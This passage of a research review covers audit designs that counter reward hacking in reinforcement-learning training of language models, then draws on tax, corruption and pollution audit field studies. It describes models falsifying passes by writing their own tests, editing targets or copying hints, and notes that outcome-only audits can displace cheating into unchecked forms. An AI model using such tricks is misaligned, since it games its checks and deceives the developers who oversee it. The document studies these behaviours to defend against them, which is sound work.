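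Li and colleagues add up the advantages of the falsified answers and divide by the group size. With the correction that should reproduce a full audit, the result averages +0.016 over all possible audits, compared with −0.468 if every answer is audited and +0.468 if none is. On average, then, the corrected signal does not discourage falsification.

Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman proposed a way around this. The developer computes the normalised advantages of a whole group with and without an audit, and only then divides the difference by the group's audit rate, $q$. The average again matches a full audit, and the variance is $(1-q)/q$ times the squared change in the advantage. The noise has the same form as before, but nothing caps the correction.

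### What to pay for a caught falsification, and where to look

Giving a caught falsification the same reward as an honest failure stops reinforcing the falsification but doesn't discourage it. In the earlier LeetCode group of four falsified successes and twelve honest failures, the advantages before division by the standard deviation were +2.25 and −0.75, respectively. If an audit catches all four falsifications and their reward is set to 0.5, every answer has the same reward and every advantage is zero. Meanwhile, unaudited groups continue to reward the same trick.

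If $a$ is the reward for a pass and $b$ the reward for a failure, Li and colleagues recommend a reward of $2b - a$ for a caught falsification, which is as far below $b$ as $a$ is above it. In LeetCode this reward is −2.5. The falsifications in the example then get −2.25 and the failures +0.75, the same amounts as without an audit but with opposite signs.

The weaker penalty has more effect in a group that also contains honest successes, because they raise the average reward. If four of the twelve failures had been honest successes, a caught falsification given the reward of a failure would still get an advantage of −0.75. The harsher reward matters most on problems the model can't solve honestly.

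Neither reward helps if all sixteen attempts falsify the result. A full audit lowers every reward equally, so all the advantages remain zero. A developer should therefore start auditing before the model always cheats on a problem.

The size of the advantage also suggests where to audit. In a group with $k$ passes, each pass has a normalised advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{K\,k}}$$

if the other answers all earn the failure reward. For a group of 16, this is 2.56 with two passes and 0.97 with eight. If all the passes are false, auditing the group with two passes changes the total advantage on falsifications by 5.1 per audit. Auditing the group with eight changes it by only 1.9 per audit.

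Li and colleagues therefore audit whole groups in order, starting with those that have the fewest passes. They prove that no other method that chooses whole groups by number of passes and uses a fixed penalty removes more reward from falsifications, provided that each audit is worth less in groups with more passes. In their training runs, auditing in this order at a rate of 33% suppressed falsification, while random audits at the same rate and with the same penalty did not. The approach depends on low-pass groups containing many of the falsifications, so it becomes less useful once a trick has spread to problems where most attempts pass.

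### When falsification is rare

All of these corrections need audits that catch something. Suppose one episode in 1,000 is a falsified success. Among 100,000 episodes there are 100, and a 1% audit rate will catch one on average. The chance that it catches none is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

There is also a 37% chance of catching exactly one, and a 26% chance of catching more. Dividing the number caught by the audit rate gives an estimate of zero, 100, or at least 200 falsified successes. This estimate is right on average, but it is off by at least 100% in nearly two thirds of runs. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, the developer would have to audit 3% of the episodes, or 26% if there were only ten falsified successes.

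In a run with 512 answers per step, like that of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a falsification rate of 1 in 1,000 produces about one falsified success every two steps. A 1% audit would catch one about every 195 steps. Between catches, training rewards the trick without correction. When an audit does catch one, it applies a correction of 100 times the error to that single answer, including its harmless features, such as its length or style.

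If the trick spreads to 5% of episodes, a 1% audit of 100,000 episodes would catch about 50 falsified ones. A low audit rate is therefore a reasonable way to detect tricks that become common, but it works poorly for tricks that stay rare and do serious harm each time.

Auditing some episodes more often than others can help if there is some sign of which ones are falsified. Suppose an automatic filter flags 1,000 of the 100,000 episodes, including 90 of the 100 falsified successes. With the same 1,000 audits, a developer could check half of the flagged episodes and about 0.5% of the rest. The audits would then catch about 45 falsified successes instead of one, and the standard error of the estimated total would fall from about 100 to about 45. Nearly all the remaining error comes from the ten falsified successes that the filter missed, each of which counts 198 times if an audit catches it.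 Auditing only flagged episodes would remove that noise, but those ten would then always keep their full reward.

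## Training experiments with limited audits

In theory, a developer with few audits can either punish caught falsifications more heavily or choose more carefully what to audit. Either approach may fail in a real network, where optimisers, normalisation and noise complicate the calculation. To test what works, several research groups in 2026 trained language models with a limited supply of audits or correct answers. The models and tasks were small, but the researchers could check every answer for their own records, so they know how much their audits missed.

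### A check that reads two digits

Moya and colleagues gave a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, a task with an obvious gap in its grading. Each prompt contains six digits, all 1s and 2s, and a rule that replaces each digit with a pair. For example, the rule 1 → 21 and 2 → 11 turns 121122 into 211121211111. The automatic check tests only the last two digits of the model's answer. The prompt also contains a hint whose last two digits are right but whose first ten contain an error, so a model that copies the hint passes without applying the rule.

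The researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that fail the check. After this, 69.5% of its test answers passed the check and 30.5% were fully correct. Twenty rounds of ordinary GRPO, with sixteen answers per round, raised the pass rate to 99.4% and lowered the share that were fully correct to 2.2%.

In other runs, they audited each accepted answer with a fixed probability and used the results in the projected correction described earlier. Correctness was 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer, 93.9% when they audited half and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them.

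Auditing a quarter of the answers was probably enough because of how the experiment scales its correction. Each correction is at least as long as the optimiser's step, however few falsifications the audits caught. A lower audit rate therefore makes the correction's direction less accurate but doesn't make the correction weaker. At the start, about six of the sixteen answers in a round are falsified successes, and a 25% audit catches one or two of them. In roughly one round in six it catches none, and the model gets no correction. The model had also learned the honest method during fine-tuning, so the audits only had to change which of two known behaviours it favoured.

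The projection itself mattered less. Without it, correctness after five rounds of full auditing was 66% instead of 85%, but by the end it was 98.4%, slightly higher than with the projection.

Every accepted answer in these runs had some chance of being audited. In a smaller simulation, Moya and colleagues audited the same subset of answers throughout training. Falsification remained common when that subset was small.

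### Two environments where cheating has already started

Li and colleagues studied which answers to audit when the budget is fixed. They used the LeetCode environment of Wong and colleagues, where Qwen3-4B can write its own `run_tests()`, and a second environment from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). In the second environment, the model receives a test file and a solution file that contains some numbers and a target. It has to write an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. If the numbers are 3, 5 and 7 and the target is 26, 3 × 7 + 5 works. A model that can't find this expression may change the target to 15 and write 3 + 5 + 7, or rewrite the test so that it always passes.

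Models differ in how readily they learn such tricks. Of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning alone, two learned to cheat. One was Qwen2.5-3B, which eventually falsified about 60% of its answers, always by changing the target. Li and colleagues used this model for their own Countdown-Code runs.

Every run began from a checkpoint at which ordinary training had already taught the model to cheat. Falsified successes made up 24.2% of its answers in LeetCode and 25.4% in Countdown-Code. Each run lasted 40 steps of 256 answers. The audit budget was a fixed share of the answers that passed the measurement, normally 33% in LeetCode and 28% in Countdown-Code. Unless stated otherwise, a caught falsification received the reflected penalty, a reward as far below the reward for an honest failure as the reward for a pass is above it. This was −2.5 in LeetCode and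 −0.8 in Countdown-Code.

The main designs differ only in how they spend the budget. One picks single passes at random. Another picks problems at random and audits every pass among the model's attempts at each of them. The targeted design also audits whole groups of attempts, but starts with the groups that have the fewest passes. Li and colleagues fixed the designs and the decision rule for each comparison before its runs began. In LeetCode they found:

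| Audits | Falsified successes, last ten steps | Correct answers, last ten steps | Audits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one run) | 53% | 37% | 0 |
| Random answers | 46–56% | 29–40% | about 2,650 |
| Random groups | 36–52% | 33–43% | 2,451–2,714 |
| Groups with fewest passes first | 0–0.2% | 34–42% | 1,314–1,385 |
| Every pass | 0% | 35–44% | every pass |

The ranges cover three runs of each design. With random audits, falsification spread almost as it did with no audits. Targeted audits removed it within about ten steps. The targeted design also used about half as many audits, because the audit budget is a share of passing answers and fewer answers passed once the model stopped cheating.

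The model also falsified answers to 119 problems outside the training set. It falsified 49–62% of them after random group audits and at most 0.3% after targeted audits. The share of correct answers hardly differed between the audit designs, in training or on the new problems, so the falsified successes had mostly replaced honest failures.

### Were the random audits too rare?

Li and colleagues did not set out to test the deterrence condition, and they never varied the rate of random audits around its break-even point. But the condition does make a prediction about their runs. The reflected penalty makes the loss from a caught falsification equal to the gain from an uncaught one, so random audits need a rate of at least 50%. As the example of a single audited episode showed, falsifying in LeetCode at a 33% audit rate still earned about 1 point more on average than an honest failure. In Countdown-Code,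 the average gain was

$$0.72\times 1 - 0.28\times 1 = 0.44$$

Random audits failed in both environments. In the single Countdown-Code run with random groups, half of the late answers were falsified successes.

The more lenient version of the condition compares falsifying with an honest attempt. Because the model solved roughly 40% of the LeetCode problems, this version would require an audit rate of only about 30%, slightly below the actual rate. It fails here because the model can cheat without giving up on the problem. An answer can contain both a serious solution and its own `run_tests()`. Such an answer passes any audit of outcomes if the solution is right, and the fake test still gives it a 67% chance of keeping the full reward if the solution is wrong.

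The model's answers fit this explanation. Late in the runs with random group audits, 84–95% of answers defined their own tests, including nearly all the correct ones. On a separate set of problems, the model wrote its own tests about equally often for easy and hard problems, but it falsified 2% of its answers on the easiest third and 32% on the hardest. When adding a trick has no downside, the developer has to plan for the full 50%.

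Other runs with random audits used heavier penalties, which should lower the required audit rate. The table gives each penalty as a multiple of the gain, $R$.

| Random audits | Penalty | Break-even rate | Actual rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode, answers or groups | $R$ | 50% | 33% | Falsification spread in all six runs |
| Countdown-Code, groups | $R$ | 50% | 28% | Falsification spread (one run) |
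| Countdown-Code, answers, no normalisation | $6.1R$ | 14% | 28% | Below 1% in all three runs |
| Countdown-Code, answers, with normalisation | $6.1R$ | 14% | 28% | 19% (one run) |
| LeetCode, groups | $4R$ | 20% | 40% | Not suppressed in either run |
| LeetCode, answers | $4R$ | 20% | 40% | Suppressed in one run, 14% in the other |

The penalty of $6.1R$ comes from the inverse-probability correction. When the correction targets the reflected penalty, the break-even rate is always half the actual rate, so falsifying should no longer raise the expected reward. This held in the runs without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

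The condition is unreliable in the last three rows, which use that division. With 40% audits and a penalty of $4R$, random group audits failed twice in LeetCode, even though falsifying there loses 3 points on average. They failed because normalised advantages are capped. If every pass in a group is false, auditing the whole group only reverses the advantages, so the developer needs to audit half of such groups, as if the penalty were only $R$.

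When single-answer audits carry a heavy penalty, one punished answer widens the scale used to score its whole group, which shrinks the rewards for uncaught falsifications in that group. Li and colleagues calculated the effect for a group of sixteen attempts with ten passes, eight of them false. At a 40% audit rate and the heavy penalty, the sum of the falsified answers' advantages divided by the group size was +0.03 with whole-group audits, which still encourages falsifying, and −0.15 with single-answer audits, which discourages it.

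The division can also make a mild penalty stronger. In one LeetCode run, Li and colleagues gave caught falsifications −0.25 instead of −2.5. With this penalty, the deterrence condition would require a random audit rate of 80%, but the targeted audits worked anyway. A developer who uses normalised GRPO should therefore not set an audit rate from the raw rewards alone.

### Why targeting worked, and what it gives up

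Random audits apply the same insufficient rate to every problem, while the targeted design audits some groups completely and others not at all. Falsifying is certain to lose in the audited groups, and because the same network handles every problem, the model presumably learns to avoid it in the other groups too. As the previous section explained, an uncaught falsification also gets its largest advantage when few other attempts pass, so each audit in these groups removes more undeserved reward. Targeted audits also caught falsifications more often in the first five steps (55–63% of audits, compared with 44–46% for random groups).

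Targeted audits also need the penalty to be effective. In one set of LeetCode runs, Li and colleagues audited eight groups per step and gave caught falsifications the same reward as an honest failure. Late falsification was 46% when they audited the groups with the fewest passes and 42% when they chose groups at random. It was 0.04% when they audited the eight groups with the fewest passes and applied the reflected penalty.

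Auditing every pass did not reliably prevent falsification when the audit only took back the gain and added no penalty. In three such runs by Li and colleagues, the rate of falsification late in training was 21%, 1% and 8%. These audits also accepted correct answers that defined their own tests, which helped the habit of defining tests persist.

Khalifa and colleagues had better results with mild penalties on Qwen2.5-7B, which they had first fine-tuned on data that included some cheating. They detected every falsification but gave it 25% to 75% of the reward for a pass, while a failure earned nothing. Falsification still fell below 20%, and honest performance kept improving. This probably worked because the model could solve many of the puzzles, and its correct answers could raise the group average above the reward for a caught falsification.

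Targeted audits could indefinitely miss a trick that works mainly on easy-looking problems, because the budget runs out before they reach the groups with the most passes. In the LeetCode runs without a penalty, the share of falsifications in groups with at least twelve passes out of sixteen rose from about half to over 80%. By then, the lowest-pass groups contained no more falsifications than randomly chosen groups. A developer also cannot use targeted audits alone to estimate how much falsification there is overall.

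The design also seems to need an early start. A budget of 20% was enough in two runs that started from the usual checkpoint, step 80 of ordinary training. In one run that started at step 120, the same budget left late falsification at 31%. A developer who waits for unmistakable evidence of cheating may need a much larger budget.

### Smaller budgets

With a 10% budget, the targeted audits failed in LeetCode, leaving late falsification at 40% and 45% in two runs. The smaller budget also didn't save much work. One of the failed runs used 801 audits because the model kept producing falsified passes to audit, while the successful runs with a 20% budget used roughly 800 to 870.

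Li and colleagues made the 10% budget work by strengthening the correction after normalisation. They multiplied the change in the audited groups' advantages by 3.1, and late falsification fell to 0.04% with 456 audits, fewer than one for every twenty answers. They also applied the group-level correction of Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman to randomly chosen groups, which reduced late falsification to 0.8% with 540 audits. Each result comes from one run, but the second shows that random audits can work at rates well below 50% if the correction is strong enough.

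A heavier penalty before normalisation was less effective. With targeted audits at 10% and a caught falsification worth −11.5, the falsification rate fell to 2% halfway through the run, climbed back to 10% by the end, and reached 45% within ten steps of further training. A design can look successful for fifteen steps and then fail, so every 40-step result here warrants caution.

To predict which designs would work, Li and colleagues sampled the starting model's answers to about 1,000 problems and calculated whether each design would, on average, raise or lower the rate of falsified answers. Their calculations correctly predicted the outcome in 33 of 39 runs, where success meant late falsification below 2% and failure meant 10% or more. They had recorded 16 of the predictions before training. Of these, 13 held, and the other three runs ended between the two thresholds.

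The record is good but less impressive than the count of 39 runs suggests, because many of them repeat one design with a different random seed and nobody has compared the method with a simpler rule. The size of the calculated push was also a poor predictor of which of two designs would do better. Li and colleagues built a rule that improved on the targeted design by this measure, but late falsification in training was 48% with that rule, compared with 31% for the targeted design in the matching run. The prediction also requires its own audits. On one sample of 1,000 Countdown-Code problems, the researchers checked all 5,250 passes, nearly four times as many as they audit in a targeted run.

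### The cost of noisy corrections

Suppressing falsification is useful only if the model also learns the task. In Countdown-Code, several designs removed most of the cheating but differed in how many new puzzles the model could solve after training. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 new puzzles relative to the targeted design, which reached about 52% in two of its three runs.

| Audits in Countdown-Code | Falsified successes, last ten steps | Accuracy on new puzzles, in points | Audits per run |
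|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with fewest passes first | below 1% | baseline | 1,393–1,403 |
| Every pass | below 2% | −2.2 to +2.1 | 4,931–5,089 |
| Random groups (one run) | 50% | −5.3 | 2,368 |
| Random answers, inverse-probability correction | below 1% | −11.8 to −6.1 | 1,225–1,355 |
| Random groups, group-level correction | 0.4–2.2% | −11.5 to −8.0 | 1,429 in one run |
| Same, but more audits in low-pass groups (one run) | 0.3% | −1.2 | 1,498 |

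The inverse-probability and group-level corrections are both designed to reproduce the average effect of a full audit. A full audit did about as well as the targeted design, so this goal can't explain the lost accuracy. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the randomness of the corrections and to how they allocated the audits. When they kept the group-level correction but made audits more likely for groups with fewer passes, they recovered most of the lost accuracy.

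This compromise avoids the blind spot of strict targeting because every group keeps at least a 10% chance of an audit. It may be the most attractive design tested, but the evidence is a single run. The researchers also chose the audit probabilities using the 5,250 checked passes mentioned above, which they did not count in the design's budget.

Some of the lost accuracy came from answers that ran into the length limit. The inverse-probability correction left 3–14% of answers unfinished, compared with at most 1.6% for the targeted design. A higher limit would not have closed the gap, because only 9 of 1,779 unfinished answers turned out correct when the researchers doubled the limit and let the model continue. In LeetCode, the group-level correction had no detectable effect on accuracy, but accuracy there barely changed even when cheating was widespread, so the comparison provides little evidence.

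Li and colleagues report that Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman measured the noise in such corrections on recorded attempts by coding agents, without training a model. Sakib and colleagues favoured auditing groups with more passes to reduce that noise, the opposite of the order that worked best in training. A developer who wants an accurate estimate may therefore need to audit different groups from one who wants to train the model.

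Moya and colleagues' method did not transfer well either. In Countdown-Code, where Li and colleagues trained all of the model's parameters, the original correction ruined the model within one step. Li and colleagues then adapted it to the optimiser, and late falsification rose to 65% with the projection and 15% without it. The adapted version lacks the original's guarantees, and each figure comes from one run. Still, the good results on the digit task may owe a lot to the task being simple and the model having already practised the honest solution.

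### Correct answers for a fifth of the problems

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, studied a related budget problem in which the false rewards come from ordinary mistakes rather than tampering. A model answers each mathematics problem several times, and training treats its most common answer as correct without checking it. When that answer is wrong, training rewards the error and makes it more common. In their runs, performance improved at first and then collapsed.

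The remedy was to obtain the true answer for 20% of the problems. Wang and colleagues compared ways of choosing them on Qwen3 models of three sizes. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

| How 20% of the problems were chosen | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No true answers at all | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| At random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| Where the model's answers varied most | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
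| Where the true answer would change the update most | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| CARE, the learned method | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True answers for every problem | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Checking a random 20% of problems worked no better than having no true answers. The unchecked 80% still contained enough wrong majority answers to cause a collapse. Choosing the problems where the model seemed least certain didn't help much either, perhaps because most attempts agree on some of the damaging errors.

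Selecting problems by how much their true answers would change the update is impractical, because it requires having those answers already. CARE instead predicts the change from signals such as answer length, the spread of answers and the network's internal activity. It trains its predictors on the true answers it has already obtained. For each batch, it keeps the majority answers that look most reliable, obtains true answers for the doubtful problems where they should matter most, and drops the other doubtful problems from training.

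Dropping problems probably explains much of CARE's success. CARE beat the method that used perfect information to choose what to audit, but that method still trained on every remaining wrong majority answer. The other methods also did better when Wang and colleagues trained them only on the problems with true answers. A developer with few audits can therefore leave an episode out of training instead of auditing it or trusting it.

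However, discarding unaudited groups can have side effects. When Li and colleagues trained only on audited groups in Countdown-Code, the model stopped cheating but began to write much longer responses. On new puzzles, 34% of its responses contained no answer, nearly all because they reached the length limit.

Li and colleagues also tried the perfect-information rule from this work in Countdown-Code. It suppressed falsification with 648 audits, compared with 1,403 for the targeted design in the matching run, at about the same accuracy. Better predictions could therefore cut audits by up to half in that environment.

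### When an audit takes an hour

The audits in all these experiments required little work. In Countdown-Code, the strong verifier only has to evaluate one line of arithmetic. Khalifa and colleagues point out that a simple comparison of files would catch every falsification in their environment, because the model can't cheat there without editing something it should leave alone.

The targeted LeetCode run with 1,385 audits checked 13.5% of all answers over 40 training steps. If each audit took an engineer an hour, this would require about eight months of full-time work. At that rate, auditing the same share of answers in a run the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's would take around 360 working years. The strengthened correction at a 10% budget would reduce this to about 120 working years, if a result from one run of a 4B model holds at that scale.

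The targeted design still requires audits once the model is honest. Its budget is a share of all passes, so a better model, which passes more often, requires more audits. It is unknown whether the developer could then audit less, because Li and colleagues kept that share fixed and did not test whether falsification returns over longer training. They also started every run after cheating had emerged, so the experiments don't show what audit rate would stop a model from discovering a trick.

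The strong verifiers were also reliable. Li and colleagues warn that a verifier with blind spots would push the model towards those blind spots. An engineer with an hour to check each answer would probably have more blind spots than a test suite for a LeetCode problem.

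## Field studies of random audits on people and firms

The audits in the training experiments took seconds and were almost always right. Governments have more experience with audits that take days, and some have let researchers choose at random whom to audit or warn. These studies show how people and firms with real money at stake respond when an audit becomes more likely.

### Income that someone else reports

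The United States opens about one audit for every 530 tax returns. At that rate, the standard theory predicts that almost everyone should hide some income. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) used a field experiment in Denmark to explain most of why they don't. The study took a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. In the first year, the tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half.

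In Denmark, third parties such as employers and banks report about 95% of all income directly to the tax authority. The audits found that taxpayers had hidden only 0.3% of this income. Of the income that nobody else reports, such as much of what the self-employed earn, they had hidden roughly 40%. Together these figures give an overall evasion rate of about

$$0.95\times 0.3\% + 0.05\times 40\% \approx 2.3\%$$

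Danes therefore look very honest on average, although they hide a large share of the income that only an audit could reveal.

The deterrence condition fits taxpayers better if it uses the chance of being caught instead of the audit rate. As Slemrod pointed out, an employer's report exposes a hidden salary without any audit. Audits, which are rare, are the main threat only for income that no one else reports, and evasion of that income is common. This doesn't fully explain why people comply, since the audits suggest that they declared more than half of even this income. Honesty or an exaggerated fear of audits may be the reason.

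A developer therefore can't cite taxpayers' compliance as proof that rare audits of training episodes are enough. A second measurement can serve the same purpose as an employer's wage report only if the model cannot alter it, because a model gains from any record it can falsify. An employer who deducts wages from taxable profits, by contrast, gains nothing by understating them.

### Warning letters

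A year after the Danish audits, the tax authority sent letters to randomly chosen taxpayers from both halves of the sample. Some letters announced a certain audit and others a 50% chance of one. This let Kleven and colleagues study the effects of past and announced audits separately. Both led people to report more of the income that third parties don't report, and announcing a certain audit had a larger effect than announcing a 50% chance. Neither changed how much people reported of the income that third parties also report, where there was almost no evasion to deter.

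In an earlier experiment, in 1995, Minnesota warned 1,724 randomly selected taxpayers by letter that it would closely examine the returns they were about to file. Slemrod, Blumenthal and Christian (2001), in *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, compared the change in these taxpayers' payments from the previous year with the change in a group that had received no letter. Taxpayers with low and middle incomes paid more after the warning, and the response was much stronger among those with more opportunity to evade. Among people who had no income from self-employment or farming and did not pay estimated tax in instalments, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. This fits the Danish pattern, since a warning can do little to raise payments from people who have little income they could hide.

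Among high earners, by contrast, reported tax fell sharply for those who received a letter compared with those who did not. *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, 1998), an earlier version of the study, suggests that these taxpayers may see an audit as a negotiation, which gives them a reason to start with a low figure. In the basic theory, an audit reveals the true income, so announcing one can only discourage evasion. But if the outcome depends partly on how well the taxpayer argues, an announcement can also prompt people to prepare their case. The Minnesota experiment does not establish that this happened, but the result is a reason to doubt that more audits always bring more honesty.

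### After the auditors leave

*The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2023) studied a random audit programme in Britain that covered more than 53,000 tax returns. Audited taxpayers reported higher tax liabilities for five years afterwards. The effect lasted longer for more stable sources of income, perhaps because the figure auditors establish for one year remains a good guide to later years.

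Only people whose returns contained errors changed their behaviour. People the auditors cleared reported about as much as they would have without an audit. If people had mainly been responding to a general fear of audits, those who were cleared might have changed their behaviour too.

Advani and colleagues estimate that 60–65% of the revenue from audits comes from changes in what taxpayers report in later years. For every £100 that the audits recover directly, taxpayers therefore pay another £150 to £186 later. A tax authority that counts only the money it recovers directly will do too few audits.

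A tax authority may also choose the wrong kind of audit. In America, a face-to-face audit costs \$6,418 on average and an audit by letter costs \$564, according to figures that Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) cite. An authority can therefore do about eleven audits by letter for the price of one face-to-face. But a laboratory experiment suggests that a higher audit rate is not worthwhile if the audits are too superficial. In *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, Kasper and Alm varied the share of undeclared income that an audit uncovered. People complied more after effective audits and less after ineffective ones.

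People in laboratory studies sometimes cheat more right after an audit because they think another is unlikely to follow so soon. Economists call this the bomb-crater effect, after First World War soldiers who thought the newest crater was the safest place to hide. British taxpayers reported more on average after an audit, so if they reason this way, other effects outweigh it.

Brazil's national government has used lotteries to choose which municipalities to audit for misuse of federal money. Municipalities receive an average of R\$15 million (US\$4.7 million) a year in federal transfers, according to *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*, a summary by the research network J-PAL. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made later legal action 20% more likely.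 Their sample covered 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, so 292 were repeat audits, according to *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, a summary by the Brazilian institute IDP.

To explain the reduction, Avis and colleagues fitted a model of how politicians weigh the risks of corruption. They concluded that audits worked mostly by increasing politicians' fear of consequences other than losing an election. The officials who run municipal services may have responded less. Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, studied bureaucrats in the same programme, and the only short-run improvement they found was in management practices. It lasted four years and occurred only in highly corrupt municipalities. The limited response surprised them because corrupt bureaucrats can also face severe penalties.

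### Digging up village roads

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) measured theft separately from the audits, so it could detect theft that the auditors missed. Most studies of cheating can't do this because they have to rely on what audits discover. The study covered 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. The average project cost \$8,875. The government's audit agency normally had about a 4% chance of checking any given village.

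After the villages had set their budgets, but before construction began, officials in a randomly selected group of 283 villages learned that an audit was certain. The auditors would inspect the accounts and the road and read their findings aloud at a public meeting. To show that the threat was real, they audited one randomly chosen village in each of these villages' subdistricts during construction. They audited all 283 villages after the roads were finished.

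Olken sent a different team to find out how much money had disappeared. Engineers dug a square hole 40 centimetres wide at each of ten random points on every road and measured the layers of material. The team also collected prices from local suppliers and asked workers about their wages. Olken used these data to estimate what each road had cost and compared this with what the village claimed to have spent. Some sand and gravel is always lost during construction, even when nobody steals any, so the team built four short test roads with known quantities of material to measure these losses.

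| Spending examined | Missing with a 4% audit chance | Missing with a certain audit | Estimated effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main items in the road | 27.7% | 19.2% | −8.5 |
| Main items in the road and in related structures such as culverts | 29.1% | 19.9% | −9.1 |
| Road materials only | 24.0% | 16.2% | −7.8 |
| Unskilled labour only | 31.2% | 23.1% | −7.7 |

The estimated effects differ slightly from simple subtraction because they adjust for other experiments in the same villages. The separate effects on materials and labour could be due to chance. The effect on the road as a whole is also somewhat uncertain, and it shrinks to 4.8 points in one analysis that omits part of the sample. With the related structures included, the estimate stays between 8.6 and 9.1 points in every version. Olken concludes that audits that were certain to happen reduced missing spending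 by about eight percentage points, which is roughly 30% of what would otherwise have disappeared, or about \$700 per village.

The reduction happened before most of the audits. The engineers dug their holes before the final round of audits, and villages already audited during construction did no better than the others. The threat of an audit was therefore enough to change behaviour, and the auditors' instructions to correct particular problems seem to have contributed little.

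Nearly 20% of the money still disappeared even when every official knew that an audit was coming. Villages with better scores for paperwork also had less missing money, so the auditors weren't useless or wholly corrupt. However, the score for the physical condition of the road had no detectable relationship with the missing money, perhaps because inspectors can't easily judge from the surface how much rock lies underneath. The auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but most were breaches of procedure, which can be suspicious but don't prove theft. For example, half of the villages kept their daily spending records incorrectly, and 38% broke the rules on choosing suppliers.

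The penalties were also weak. Village officials were rarely prosecuted, and those found to have stolen money more often had to return it in public. In the deterrence condition, this means they lose the gain $R$ and face a penalty $L$ that is mainly embarrassment. If $L$ is close to zero, then even at an audit rate of 100%, theft pays on average unless detection is almost certain.

Audits appear to have worked better where officials had more to lose. Olken estimates that missing spending fell to about 6% in audited villages whose head faced an election within two years. That comparison is less secure than the main result because Olken did not randomize which villages would hold elections. Still, it supports Becker's view that the probability and severity of punishment reinforce each other.

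Olken tested only two audit rates, 4% and 100%. If the effect grew steadily between them, each additional ten percentage points of audit probability would save less than one percentage point of spending. Under the deterrence condition, however, each official stops stealing once the audit probability reaches a certain threshold, and those thresholds could all lie close together. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether auditing half the villages would have achieved half of the benefit or nearly all of it.

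### Jobs for relatives

The government auditors examined the accounts and the construction site but not who had worked there. Olken therefore surveyed households to find out whether officials had shifted to favouritism in hiring, which the audits would not reveal. About 30% of households had a member who worked on the road for pay. Making an audit certain raised the chance of a paid job by 8 percentage points for relatives of village officials and by 14 points for relatives of the person running the project, compared with villages under the usual system.

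Olken found suggestive but not conclusive evidence that officials who faced an audit hired relatives corruptly, rather than because they wanted workers they could trust. If trust were the reason, officials should also have hired more people with many social connections, and Olken found no clear sign of this. Relatives were also more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs. If the jobs were a substitute for theft, officials probably preferred theft, since they relied on the jobs more only when stealing had become riskier.

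Another part of the experiment shows a similar limit. In some villages, Olken's team distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for their spending. Attendance rose by about 40%, and missing spending on labour fell by 14 to 22 percentage points, but missing spending on materials did not fall. Workers had more personal interest in recovering their own wages than in securing a thicker layer of gravel, which would benefit everyone. Because materials made up 68% of spending and unskilled labour only 20%, the invitations had little effect on total missing spending. In villages that also expected an audit, the shift from stealing wages to stealing materials seemed stronger, but most of these estimates could be due to chance.

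In training, an audit that checks only outcomes could similarly displace cheating into forms it doesn't check. A developer who sees fewer failed audits should therefore check some episodes for those other forms. Otherwise, the developer can't tell whether the cheating has stopped or moved. The Indonesian results suggest that displacement need not be complete, since officials gave more jobs to relatives but much less money went missing.

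### Factory inspectors who choose their targets

The pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat used its own judgment to decide which factories to inspect. Economists persuaded it to add random inspections in an experiment with 960 industrial plants (J-PAL's summary, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). The experiment doubled the inspection rate for a treatment group and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues 2018, the original paper of the same title). The treated plants complied only slightly more often.

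Random inspections mostly reached plants that were in little danger of punishment. Using records of 10,000 dealings between plants and the regulator, Duflo and colleagues found in a 2014 draft that the regulator reserved its costly penalties largely for extreme polluters. They estimated that the average inspection imposed only about half as much cost on a plant in the treatment group as in the control group. A plant whose violations were too mild to attract a penalty could still expect almost no punishment, even with twice as many inspections.

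When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on the worst offenders. Half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Duflo and colleagues estimate that these inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. The estimate comes from a simulation based on the experiment, so it depends on how well their model describes the plants and the regulator. They also found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

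Targeted audits also beat random ones in Li and colleagues' training runs, but every falsification caught in those runs received the same penalty. In Gujarat, targeting mattered because most violations were unlikely to lead to a serious penalty. Random audits could work better for a developer than they did in Gujarat if the developer penalises every falsification that an audit finds.

Even if random inspections deter little pollution by themselves, a modest number of them can reveal dirty plants that the regulator's targeting overlooks.

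### From taxpayers to trained models

These studies vary the audit rate in ways that a training run cannot easily reproduce. Danish and Minnesotan taxpayers responded to letters warning of audits, and Indonesian officials stole less before most of them had met an auditor. A model that learns only from its rewards would not have changed its behavior in any of these three cases.

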